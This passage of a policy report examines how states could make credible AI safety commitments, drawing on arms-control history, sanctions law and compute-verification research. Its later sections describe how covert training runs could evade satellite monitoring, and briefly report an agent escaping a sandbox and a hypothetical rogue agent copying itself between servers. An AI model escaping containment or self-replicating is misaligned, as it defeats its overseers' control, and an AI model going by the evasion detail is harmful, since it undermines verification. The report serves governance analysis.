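There has been little public follow-up. In February 2026 the American delegation proposed that the planned verification group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to verify the promise of cooperation too. By August, compromise wording based on Article I had settled most of that dispute, but the United States was still questioning references to "legally-binding" measures. Its side event on 20 August was about helping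 the victims of an attack, and CBW Events' daily accounts of the two sessions do not describe any further presentation of the AI system.

AI could help with the yearly declarations, which hardly anyone reads. A model could translate a hundred of them overnight, compare each with the previous year's and flag any laboratory missing from the new one. It could also compare them with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images.

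Judging compliance would be much harder. A model would have far more data about open countries than closed ones, so it might find more oddities in Denmark than in North Korea. If the United States ran the system, Russia would dismiss any finding against it. If all the parties ran it together, a violator could study the system and learn what to hide. Iran has already objected to letting the treaty's staff compile much simpler information about the declarations from open sources.

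Russia committed to nothing by praising a system with no published rules on data, access or who makes the final judgement, so its welcome is weak evidence of what it would accept. The United States could learn more by proposing a small trial on declarations that are already public and asking Russia to help choose the questions.

### What sanctions law allows

Sanctions hinder talks much less than many people assume. They limit what the parties can do together afterwards, and those limits differ greatly between the four states.

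UN law is strictest on North Korea. Security Council Resolution 2321, adopted in 2016, requires all states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people who represent North Korea or are officially sponsored by it. Medical exchanges are exempt. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a Security Council committee must approve each activity. In other fields, the cooperating government can decide for itself that the work will not help North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes, but it must notify the committee first.

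Most AI safety research would probably fall under the second rule. South Korea, for example, could legally run a joint project with North Korean scientists on detecting AI-written malware if it made that judgement and sent the notice. Few governments would want to defend such a decision. Resolution 2270 also bars giving North Koreans specialised teaching in subjects that could help those weapons programmes, including advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences. Resolution 2397 bans supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips.

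The UN measures on Iran are narrower. The resolutions that returned in September 2025, which Russia and China consider invalid, restrict nuclear and missile technology, major weapons, and dealings with listed people and organisations. They also call on states to prevent specialised teaching that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its means of delivering nuclear weapons. They do not suspend scientific cooperation in general, so they would allow a project on AI incidents that avoided those subjects and listed partners.

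American law is the larger barrier for Iran. Without an exemption or a licence, Americans may not export goods, technology or services to Iran or its government. The Treasury grants general licences, which are published and cover anyone who meets their conditions, and specific licences, which it grants in response to a single applicant's request.

"Services" can cover work as ordinary as editing. In 2003 the Treasury told the IEEE, a US-based international association of engineers, that editing papers by Iranian authors required a licence. It reversed most of that position in 2004 and later issued a general licence for publishing. That licence excludes work for the Iranian government, other than state universities and research institutes.

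Congress has separately exempted information that already exists in finished form. An American laboratory may therefore send its published safety reports to the Iranian government, but writing a new report at that government's request would be a service, which the exemption does not cover. Another general licence lets Iranians who do not represent their government attend public conferences, as long as nobody gives them controlled technology.

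American rules also allow the official business of the US government, and of the UN and certain related organisations. A new AI safety body could probably rely on this permission if it were inside the UN. Otherwise, the Treasury would need to add it to the list of permitted organisations or issue a new licence, and its founders should request this before they invite Iran.

Russia faces targeted restrictions, not a complete embargo. The United States bans providing some services to anyone in Russia, including certain IT consulting and cloud services for business software. It also prohibits nearly all dealings with listed organisations, which include Sberbank and Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow. These rules could complicate even a channel for sharing information about incidents. Russia's national centre for computer incidents belongs to the FSB, the security service, which the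 United States has sanctioned since 2016. American officials can contact the centre on government business, but a company would need legal advice before sending it a detailed technical analysis.

Most restrictions on China apply to particular technologies and organisations. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American technology without a licence. It includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers take part in international discussions of AI safety. Americans may still talk to them and share published research.

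After the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, some American firms were unsure what the rules allowed and stopped contributing to standards meetings that Huawei attended. The department has since changed its rules so that companies can share less-sensitive technology with listed organisations when drafting public standards. Those changes do not override the embargoes on Iran and North Korea.

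The table sorts the main activities for an American participant. "Barred" means that the law forbids the activity or officials would almost certainly refuse a licence.

| Activity | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a UN meeting | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Reporting an incident between governments | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
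| New joint research | Permitted, unless it involves controlled technology | Permitted with unlisted partners on unrestricted subjects; otherwise licensable | Licensable | Licensable, with UN notice or approval |
| Supplying software that is not public | Often permitted; licensable if controlled | Mostly licensable; advanced software barred | Licensable for a few uses; otherwise barred | Barred, with rare exceptions |
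| Supplying advanced chips or computing power | Licensable for some chips; the best are barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

A state that has the right to participate may still be unable to. The United States has to admit delegates to UN headquarters in New York, but in 2020 it refused a visa to Iran's foreign minister. Meetings in Geneva avoid that problem. Banks can also block payments. Iran lost its vote in the General Assembly in 2021 because it was behind on its dues and banks would not process the payment. It paid that June from funds frozen in South Korea, after the US Treasury approved the transfer.

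In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and the US Treasury issued matching general licences within two weeks. A similar exception to sanctions could cover incident reports, safety warnings and the drafting of common definitions. It would give Iran and Russia almost nothing of military value, and it would let companies pass on urgent warnings without first hiring a lawyer.

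### Ways to limit a veto

The BWC's rules of procedure already allow votes, but the parties have never held one. Most governments expect to be in the minority some day, so they don't want to set the precedent. The United States has as much reason for caution as Russia does. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), several delegations wanted to continue the protocol talks without the United States in 2001, but the consensus rule stopped them.

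Voting can let a treaty's members act even when some of them object. In 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let their inspectors identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia and Iran voted against, and either could have blocked the decision under a consensus rule. Both stayed in the treaty after losing the vote.

Governments can also move a blocked text to another forum. Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which passed it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia and the three objectors have stayed out, so the treaty does not bind several of the states that many supporters most wanted to restrain. Some BWC delegates have begun to discuss moving part of their work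 to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X.

Splitting a negotiation into separate tracks can keep disputes over hard issues from blocking agreement on easier ones. Meyer tried this with the special conference in 2024. But states often accept a text they dislike because they get something elsewhere. In August 2026, for example, India said that delegations could not be seen to give in on sanctions without knowing what they would gain in other parts of the report. Iran would have little reason to cooperate on a track that offers it nothing.

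Smaller changes to the rules might achieve more. Russia could stop the annual meetings because the parties had to adopt the rules of procedure each time. If an AI forum adopted its rules once, including the rights of observers, and kept them until members agreed on a change, the same objection would have no effect. The BWC parties have been debating a similar choice for their new mechanisms. Some want each review conference to renew them, which would let one state end them by refusing. Others want them to continue until a conference decides to stop them, so that one state could block an attempt to end them.

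The draft also provides for temporary expert groups on urgent subjects. One proposal would let the chair of the science mechanism suggest such a group in writing, and the group would go ahead unless a party objected. Any party could still veto the group, but it would have to object openly and promptly.

Scientific bodies have the least need for consensus, because they can report a disagreement without resolving it. The scientific committee proposed for the BWC would have up to 25 experts, serving as individuals, and many delegations would let it record opposing views. An AI panel could do the same. If 23 members thought that a model could help someone build a weapon and two did not, governments would learn more from seeing both opinions than from a sentence that all 25 could sign. Politics would remain a factor, since governments would nominate the experts, and in August Russia was still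 insisting that the question of consensus in the BWC's science mechanism stay open.

Methods for overriding a state's objection, such as outvoting it, work best when the other states can go ahead without it. A forum could outvote Iran on the definition of an AI incident and lose very little, but outvoting China on a limit for frontier training would achieve nothing, because China could keep training.

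## What makes a promise credible when nobody can inspect?

A vote can't force a powerful state to keep a promise it would rather break, so the state must either benefit from keeping its word or expect to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, a few American scholars worked out when either condition is likely to hold, thinking mostly about nuclear weapons and trade.

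### Ways to bind oneself

The central idea, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, is that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has more reason to believe that it will fight.

Banks lend to a company partly because they can sue it if it doesn't repay them. Schelling contrasted this with a kidnapper who would like to release a victim but fears being identified. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but neither of them can find a way to make the promise believable. Governments are often in the victim's position, because no court can penalize them for breaking a promise.

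Schelling suggested two partial remedies. One is to promise something others can observe, even if they care about something else. A politician who buys votes in a secret ballot can't see how anyone voted, but can agree to pay only after winning. The other remedy is to divide a large bargain into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give $1 million to charity if the other does. If they take turns paying $50,000, neither risks more than one instalment.

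The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders show that they mean what they say: tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by taking a public position that people at home will punish the leader for abandoning, such as announcing on television the end of a weapons programme. A leader sinks costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. Demolishing the weapons factory also makes cheating less tempting, since the government would have to rebuild it first. Public promises probably bind a leader less in a country without elections or a free press, though rivals within a ruling party can punish a leader too.

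### When keeping a promise pays

Let G be what a state would gain by breaking a promise, after subtracting any benefit that it would forfeit directly. Let p be the chance that others detect the breach, and L what the state would lose if they did, such as trade or a rival's restraint. Breaking the promise brings G for certain and costs L with probability p, so the average result is G − pL. The state does better to keep the promise when that figure is negative, which means when

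G < p × L

Whether a state keeps a promise that nobody can inspect depends heavily on G. Suppose a state promises to guard its nuclear weapons against thieves. In this invented example, skimping on guards would save it 3 units but create a risk of theft that it counts as a loss of 5. G is therefore −2, so the state will keep its promise even if nobody is watching.

Now suppose the same state promises not to develop a secret weapon worth 50 units to it. If caught, it would lose 100, but without inspectors the chance of discovery is only 5%. The expected loss is 5, far less than the gain, so the state cheats. To deter it, others would have to raise the chance of discovery above 50% or the loss above 1,000.

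Other governments can rarely threaten a loss large enough to make up for a low chance of detection. Short of war, they can take away only what a state gets from them, and a state already under heavy sanctions gets very little. If the most they can inflict is a loss of 100 and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is 5, and the state will break any promise if it could gain more than that by doing so. Negotiators who can't improve detection therefore have to look for promises that the other side has little reason to break.

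L also depends on whether anyone would act on a discovery. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, outsiders could count large warships but had more trouble judging their weight. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, note that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and that two American aircraft carriers were over the limit. They cite a historian's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to some it knew of or suspected.

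### Why repeated dealings help

Much of this changes when the same states expect to deal with each other for years. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma many times against each opponent. In this game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do badly if both cheat. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's previous move.

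Axelrod and Robert Keohane, a scholar of international institutions, applied this to governments the following year, arguing that states cooperate more easily when they expect a long future together and can tell who cheated. Keohane also thought that international institutions could help without enforcing anything, by giving governments better information about each other and making a reputation for reliability more valuable.

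In the inequality, L can include the value of future cooperation. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 units a year to a state, and the state values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. Cooperation from next year onwards is then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. If the other side would end cooperation for good after discovering a breach, L is 90 even without a court or sanctions.

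Suppose the state can cheat every year until it is caught, with a 5% chance of being caught each year. Honest cooperation is worth 100 in total, including this year. A cheating state gets 10 plus the gain from cheating each year, but each year counts for only 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 as much as the one before. The total is (10 + gain) ÷ 0.145, which exceeds 100 once the yearly gain passes 4.5. This threshold equals p × L, or 5% of 90. A state will therefore stay honest if it could gain 1 a year from cheating, but not if it could gain 50.

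Repetition protects much less when a government cares little about the future. If next year's benefits count only half as much as this year's, perhaps because the leader may soon lose power, L falls to 10 and the limit to 0.5. Even a gain of 1 a year would then tempt the government to cheat. Repetition also fails if a single breach could decide the whole contest, because the winner would no longer need the loser's cooperation.

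### Four tests

A government also has to decide whether it can safely rely on someone else's promise. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation is more likely when a state would gain little by exploiting others and lose little if others exploited it. Together with the inequality, that suggests four questions to ask about any promise that nobody can inspect:

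1. **Does keeping the promise serve the state anyway?** If so, G is small or negative.
2. **Can outsiders see a breach?** Their chance of doing so is p.
3. **Is the harm from an undetected breach bearable?** A government can accept some risk of cheating if the cheating would not ruin it.
4. **Can the other side respond in time?** A late response may neither punish the cheat nor protect the victim.

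A promise can fail one of these tests and still be worth having. If a state strongly wants to do what it has promised, outsiders hardly need to watch it. If outsiders would see a breach at once and could easily recover from it, the state's motives matter less.

States that sign the same treaty can have different incentives to comply. The United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), while the Soviet Union saw a large military gain in them and little risk of exposure, and broke the treaty.

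### The 1963 hotline

In 1958, Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, became the first two people to propose a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders to officials in Washington. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how badly the two leaders needed a faster way to communicate.

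In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a teletype line for typed messages. They preferred it to a telephone because an outburst or a mistranslation on a call could make a crisis worse. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to use the line or to be truthful on it.

Either side could check the hotline by sending a test message, and operators did so around the clock. Neither side had anything to gain by cutting it off, because a rival it couldn't reach might launch missiles by mistake. They have kept the hotline open ever since and modernised it several times.

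It is less clear how much good the hotline has done. The first of its eleven known uses in the Cold War came in June 1967, when Israel fought its Arab neighbours. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* on 8 June, Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin, and Moscow passed the information to Egypt, which was close to what the hotline's designers had intended.

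Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Simon and Simon credit level-headed American replies for the peaceful outcome. They also point out a drawback of the line's speed. Moscow had told a KGB officer to sound out an American official on how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but their lunch took place too late to inform any decision. FAS's *Hotline* is more positive, saying that the link "proved its worth" in 1967. Both accounts fit the promise of 1963, which was only to provide a working line.

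### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, shone lights at each other's bridges and pretended to attack. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea while flying low past an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. Four years later the two governments agreed on rules for encounters on the high seas. Ships had to stay clear of each other and use agreed signals, and neither side could simulate attacks. Both sides had to give notice of dangerous activities, and their navies would meet every year to discuss problems. The rules did not restrict how many ships either navy could have or where it could send them.

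Checking was easy because the crew of a harassed ship saw the breach themselves. The American and Soviet navies also both wanted to use the world's oceans freely and avoid losing ships in pointless collisions. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, adds that the U.S.-Soviet agreement gave the Soviet navy prestige by treating it as the American navy's equal.

Pedrozo, citing an earlier article, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

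The agreement also survived periods of high tension. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaching it eight times while harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing the annual meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. The Americans went to Moscow as planned but declined the more lavish entertainment. In 1983 John Lehman, the navy secretary, said that the Soviet navy had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans complained at these meetings. The Americans had also changed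 how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

The rules covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters Moscow claimed near Crimea. According to the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, the historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. The fall in incidents is also hard to attribute to the rules alone, because relations between the two countries were improving generally in 1972.

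Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China. Chinese coastguards and fishing boats were doing most of the harassing, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. China and the United States also disagreed about which military activities the law allowed off China's coast. Pedrozo's further argument, that the Chinese navy was too weak to deserve the status such an agreement would confer, is outdated. But the legal disagreement remains, and rules of conduct are much easier to keep when both sides agree on who has a right to be there.

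### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He added toxins three months later. No other country had promised anything in return, and none gained a right to inspect.

The United States gave up little by making the promise. It kept its nuclear arsenal, and the order, reproduced in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also let it keep chemical weapons for retaliation.

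Foreign governments could see that the army was closing its production plant, but they had no good way to rule out a secret laboratory. A committee of senior US officials monitored the programme. Irwin (1971), in *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, told Nixon that the committee would report again that November. Such a review helps a president make sure that officials obey, but it does not reassure a foreign rival that doubts the president.

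The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order. The amount was too small to matter in a war but enough to kill thousands of people, and only a domestic investigation had uncovered it.

Soviet officials continued to suspect a much larger programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, later wrote that American counter-intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of secret biological work. The evidence for this is thin, but if Garthoff was right, the United States largely kept its promise while trying to make Moscow doubt that promise.

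### The 1991 nuclear initiatives

President George H. W. Bush used a similar approach on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. He announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities, from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

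Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. By most estimates the pledges affected well over 10,000 weapons. A treaty on that scale would have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union broke up within three months of Gorbachev's pledges.

There were no inspections. Each side could see some of the withdrawals, but satellites can't show whether a warhead in a bunker has been dismantled. The United States completed its withdrawals by mid-1992. By then, Soviet forces had moved their tactical weapons out of the other former republics into Russia, which suited Moscow because it feared losing control of them.

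American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia did not carry out all of its pledges, particularly on warheads for the army's short-range missiles. Russian officials have answered that the pledges were goodwill gestures, not legal duties. Outside analysts estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads today, far fewer than in 1991 but far more than the United States has. Russia probably kept some of its tactical warheads partly because the promise suited it less once the weapons were safely back in Russia and its conventional forces had decayed.

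| Promise | Served the state anyway? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Was an undetected breach bearable? | Was there time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes | Yes, at the next test message | Yes | Yes, except in the middle of a crisis |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes, for both navies | Yes, the crews saw it | Yes | Usually, though a collision could come first |
| Nixon's renunciation | Yes | Seldom | Yes, for a nuclear-armed rival | Probably |
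| 1991 initiatives | Yes at first, less so for Russia later | Withdrawals yes, destruction mostly no | Yes, both kept large long-range arsenals | Yes |

### Did they last because they required so little?

All four promises suited the governments that made them, which is a good reason to doubt that harder promises would last as well. When other scholars found that states mostly obey treaties with little enforcement, Downs and colleagues raised this objection and compared the states to a school orchestra. An orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break, so a high compliance rate is little evidence that they would keep a demanding one.

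"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" measures a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the paper's model of two countries that cut tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

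Some of the arms control cases that Downs and colleagues discuss fit this pattern. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, close to what both sides already planned. The treaties that cut missiles and armies around the end of the Cold War went much deeper, but Downs and colleagues doubt that they are good models, because the Soviet political system was changing at the time. The same doubt applies to the 1991 initiatives.

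The usual reply is that a modest agreement can prevent a disaster. A captain gives up very little by not pointing guns at a passing ship, and might avoid starting a war. Downs and colleagues accept that shallow agreements are not bad in themselves. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best evidence for this reply, though the exact numbers are uncertain. No one has shown that the hotline alone prevented a war.

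Advance notice of missile tests is another modest measure with a long record. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including where the missile will come down. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption to these notices, which continued after Russia invaded Ukraine. Notices can still go astray. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile because Norway's warning had never reached the radar crew.

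There is less evidence that small agreements lead to larger ones. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that others would follow. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial nuclear test ban less than seven weeks later, but they had been discussing one since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had given them another reason to finish it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a clearer case: the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) credits the first annual meeting under it with producing a protocol that extended protection to merchant ships.

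Nixon's renunciation helped prepare the way for the BWC, as its planners intended. A State Department history says the announcement was also meant to help win Senate consent to the Geneva Protocol, but the Senate approved neither treaty in Nixon's first term. The BWC also proved much less reliable than the smaller agreement, since the Soviet Union broke it.

Other small steps did not lead to larger ones. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build on the 1988 notices with a joint centre in Moscow, where their officers would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the governments fell out over missile defence and could not agree on who would bear the costs and legal liability. China has exchanged launch notices with Russia since 2009 but has refused a formal agreement with the United States. But it warned Washington before testing a long-range missile over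 the Pacific in 2024, which Alberque and colleagues consider a possible opening.

Schelling's idea of instalments may explain part of this mixed record. Keeping one part of a promise shows good faith only if the party was tempted to break it. Moscow was not tempted to cut the hotline, so Washington learned very little from the line staying open about whether Moscow would keep a promise that required it to give something up. The Soviet navy had to give up tactics it found useful, so American officers learned more from watching it do so.

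## Which AI safety commitments could be credible without intrusive inspection?

Whether a government would notice a rival breaking a promise about AI depends on how much of the rival's AI work it can see from outside. Research by several groups in 2025 and 2026 suggests that large sites are fairly easy to see and most other things are not.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips produce so much heat, and the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before it looks like any other building. It measures a site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

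| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, odd for so small a building | Usually |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Seldom |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No |

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Spy agencies have other sources and may do better. But these estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government tried to hide one, others could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.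 Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. They point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a determined state might not need the public grid.

Satellite images can also help check what others have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements and found that the two did not always match.

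Advanced chips leave a commercial trail because a handful of companies make nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located 15% of the chips.

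Once a company releases a model, anyone can test how well it hacks or how much it knows about pathogens. If the company publishes the weights, foreign researchers can also remove the model's safeguards and test it without them.

Publications and staff movements give weaker clues. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. A similar silence would be weaker evidence of a secret AI project, because AI companies keep results secret for commercial reasons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that open sources could catch people who break rules openly. To find a covert project, intelligence agencies would have to identify the people most likely to work on one and watch them.

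### What stays hidden

Neither satellite images nor electricity records can establish what a data centre's chips are computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It also doesn't show whose work the chips are doing, since AI companies rent computing power from others and sometimes keep the deals secret. Epoch AI writes on its website that even with a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it" (quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

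Outsiders can't test a model before its developer releases it, and developers use their strongest models internally first. Copies of the weights are even harder to find, because a stored copy gives off no heat until someone runs it.

Two trends are making outside observation less useful. Smuggled chips go to owners who do not appear in sales records, so a count of a country's chips is only a minimum. More efficient training matters more, because it reduces the number of chips needed to cheat. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally guessed higher figures.

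A rough calculation shows that satellites could miss large training runs. By the MIRI researchers' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to do 10²⁴ operations, or 32 chip-years. A run of 10²⁶ would take 3,200 chip-years, so 10,000 chips could finish it in just under four months at full speed, or almost ten months at a more realistic 40%. A site of that size, at the limit of what satellites reliably find, could therefore train a model on the scale of most of the 2026 Claude models. For a run of 10²⁵, the threshold that Anthropic now recommends to regulators, 1,000 chips would be enough, and the building housing them would look like a small hospital.

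This somewhat exaggerates how easy cheating would be. Developers also use a lot of computing power for experiments, and they need skilled staff who might reveal the project. But a developer can divide the work among several sites so that no single building stands out, and Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that training spread over many smaller sites is becoming more successful.

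Nuclear inspectors have a much better chance of catching a cheat than monitors looking for secret AI training. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. At that rate, a penalty only slightly larger than the gain from cheating would deter it. If the chance were 10%, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. Nobody has a reliable figure for secret AI training, but the chance of detecting a well-hidden site of moderate size is probably closer to 10% than to 90%.

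The ratings below apply the four tests of motive, visibility, bearable harm and time to respond. "Likely credible" means a rival could sensibly plan on the promise being kept. "Not credible" means the rival should plan as if the state had made no promise, but it is not an accusation of cheating. The ratings are judgements, and several are close calls.

### An incident channel and prompt warnings

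A channel for AI incidents, like the one the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, passes all four tests for much the same reasons as the 1963 hotline. China will probably maintain the channel but may not answer during a dispute. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

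Russia's record is better, since it has kept notifying Washington of missile launches through the war in Ukraine. Iran has had no diplomatic relations with the United States since 1980 and often communicates through Switzerland or Oman, which is slow for a fast-moving incident. North Korea uses its hotlines to show displeasure, and stopped answering routine calls from South Korea in April 2023. A channel with Iran or North Korea is worth trying because a failure would be obvious and do little harm.

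A duty to report serious incidents is a more demanding commitment. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that national rules are already converging. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, a New York law gives them about 72 hours to do so, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. A common definition might cover stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed safeguards on biology and serious loss of control. Such laws would at least ensure that a government hears about incidents at its own companies. But an AI agent could keep copying itself from server to server during those three days, so governments would need to send each other a first warning within hours.

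Governments seem more likely to disclose bad news when others will find out anyway. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. In January 2020, Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner, then admitted it as foreign evidence accumulated.

Drifting radiation can reveal a nuclear accident to other countries, but nothing comparable reveals an AI incident unless it crosses a border. A rogue agent on foreign servers would be visible to its victims, so its home government would gain little by hiding it. Outsiders would not see a stolen model or an agent caught inside a Chinese laboratory, and reporting either would embarrass the government and perhaps reveal a secret project. Developers do sometimes volunteer such news. OpenAI has said publicly that it paused training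 and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for training. A Chinese company might need official permission to disclose a similar incident. Promises of prompt notice from China, Russia and Iran are therefore partly credible. A promise from North Korea would not be credible, because it rarely admits anything of the kind.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

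Meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, Camp and Bachman (2025) call this the most significant result of the two countries' AI talks up to then. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

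Outsiders cannot check a promise not to let software decide on a nuclear launch, because the relevant software runs inside command posts that no rival will ever visit. An undetected breach could be disastrous. China is still likely to keep the promise, because its leaders have a strong motive of their own to do so. The Communist Party has always insisted on commanding the army itself, and a leader who delegated a nuclear launch to software would be giving up the most important decision he could make.

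The 2024 statement is weak because it doesn't define control. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and an officer has four minutes to agree. A human would still make the decision, but would have to rely on the system's evidence without time to question it. A government could drift into this position without noticing and still be keeping its promise.

Russia has not joined the statement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could automatically pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. A pledge of human control from Moscow would be partly credible because Moscow also fears an accidental launch, but Russia might exempt such a system. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's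 nuclear command. The law may be a bluff to deter an attempt to kill Kim Jong Un, but a promise of human control would contradict it and would not be credible. Iran has no nuclear weapons to which such a pledge could apply.

### Safety frameworks and test results

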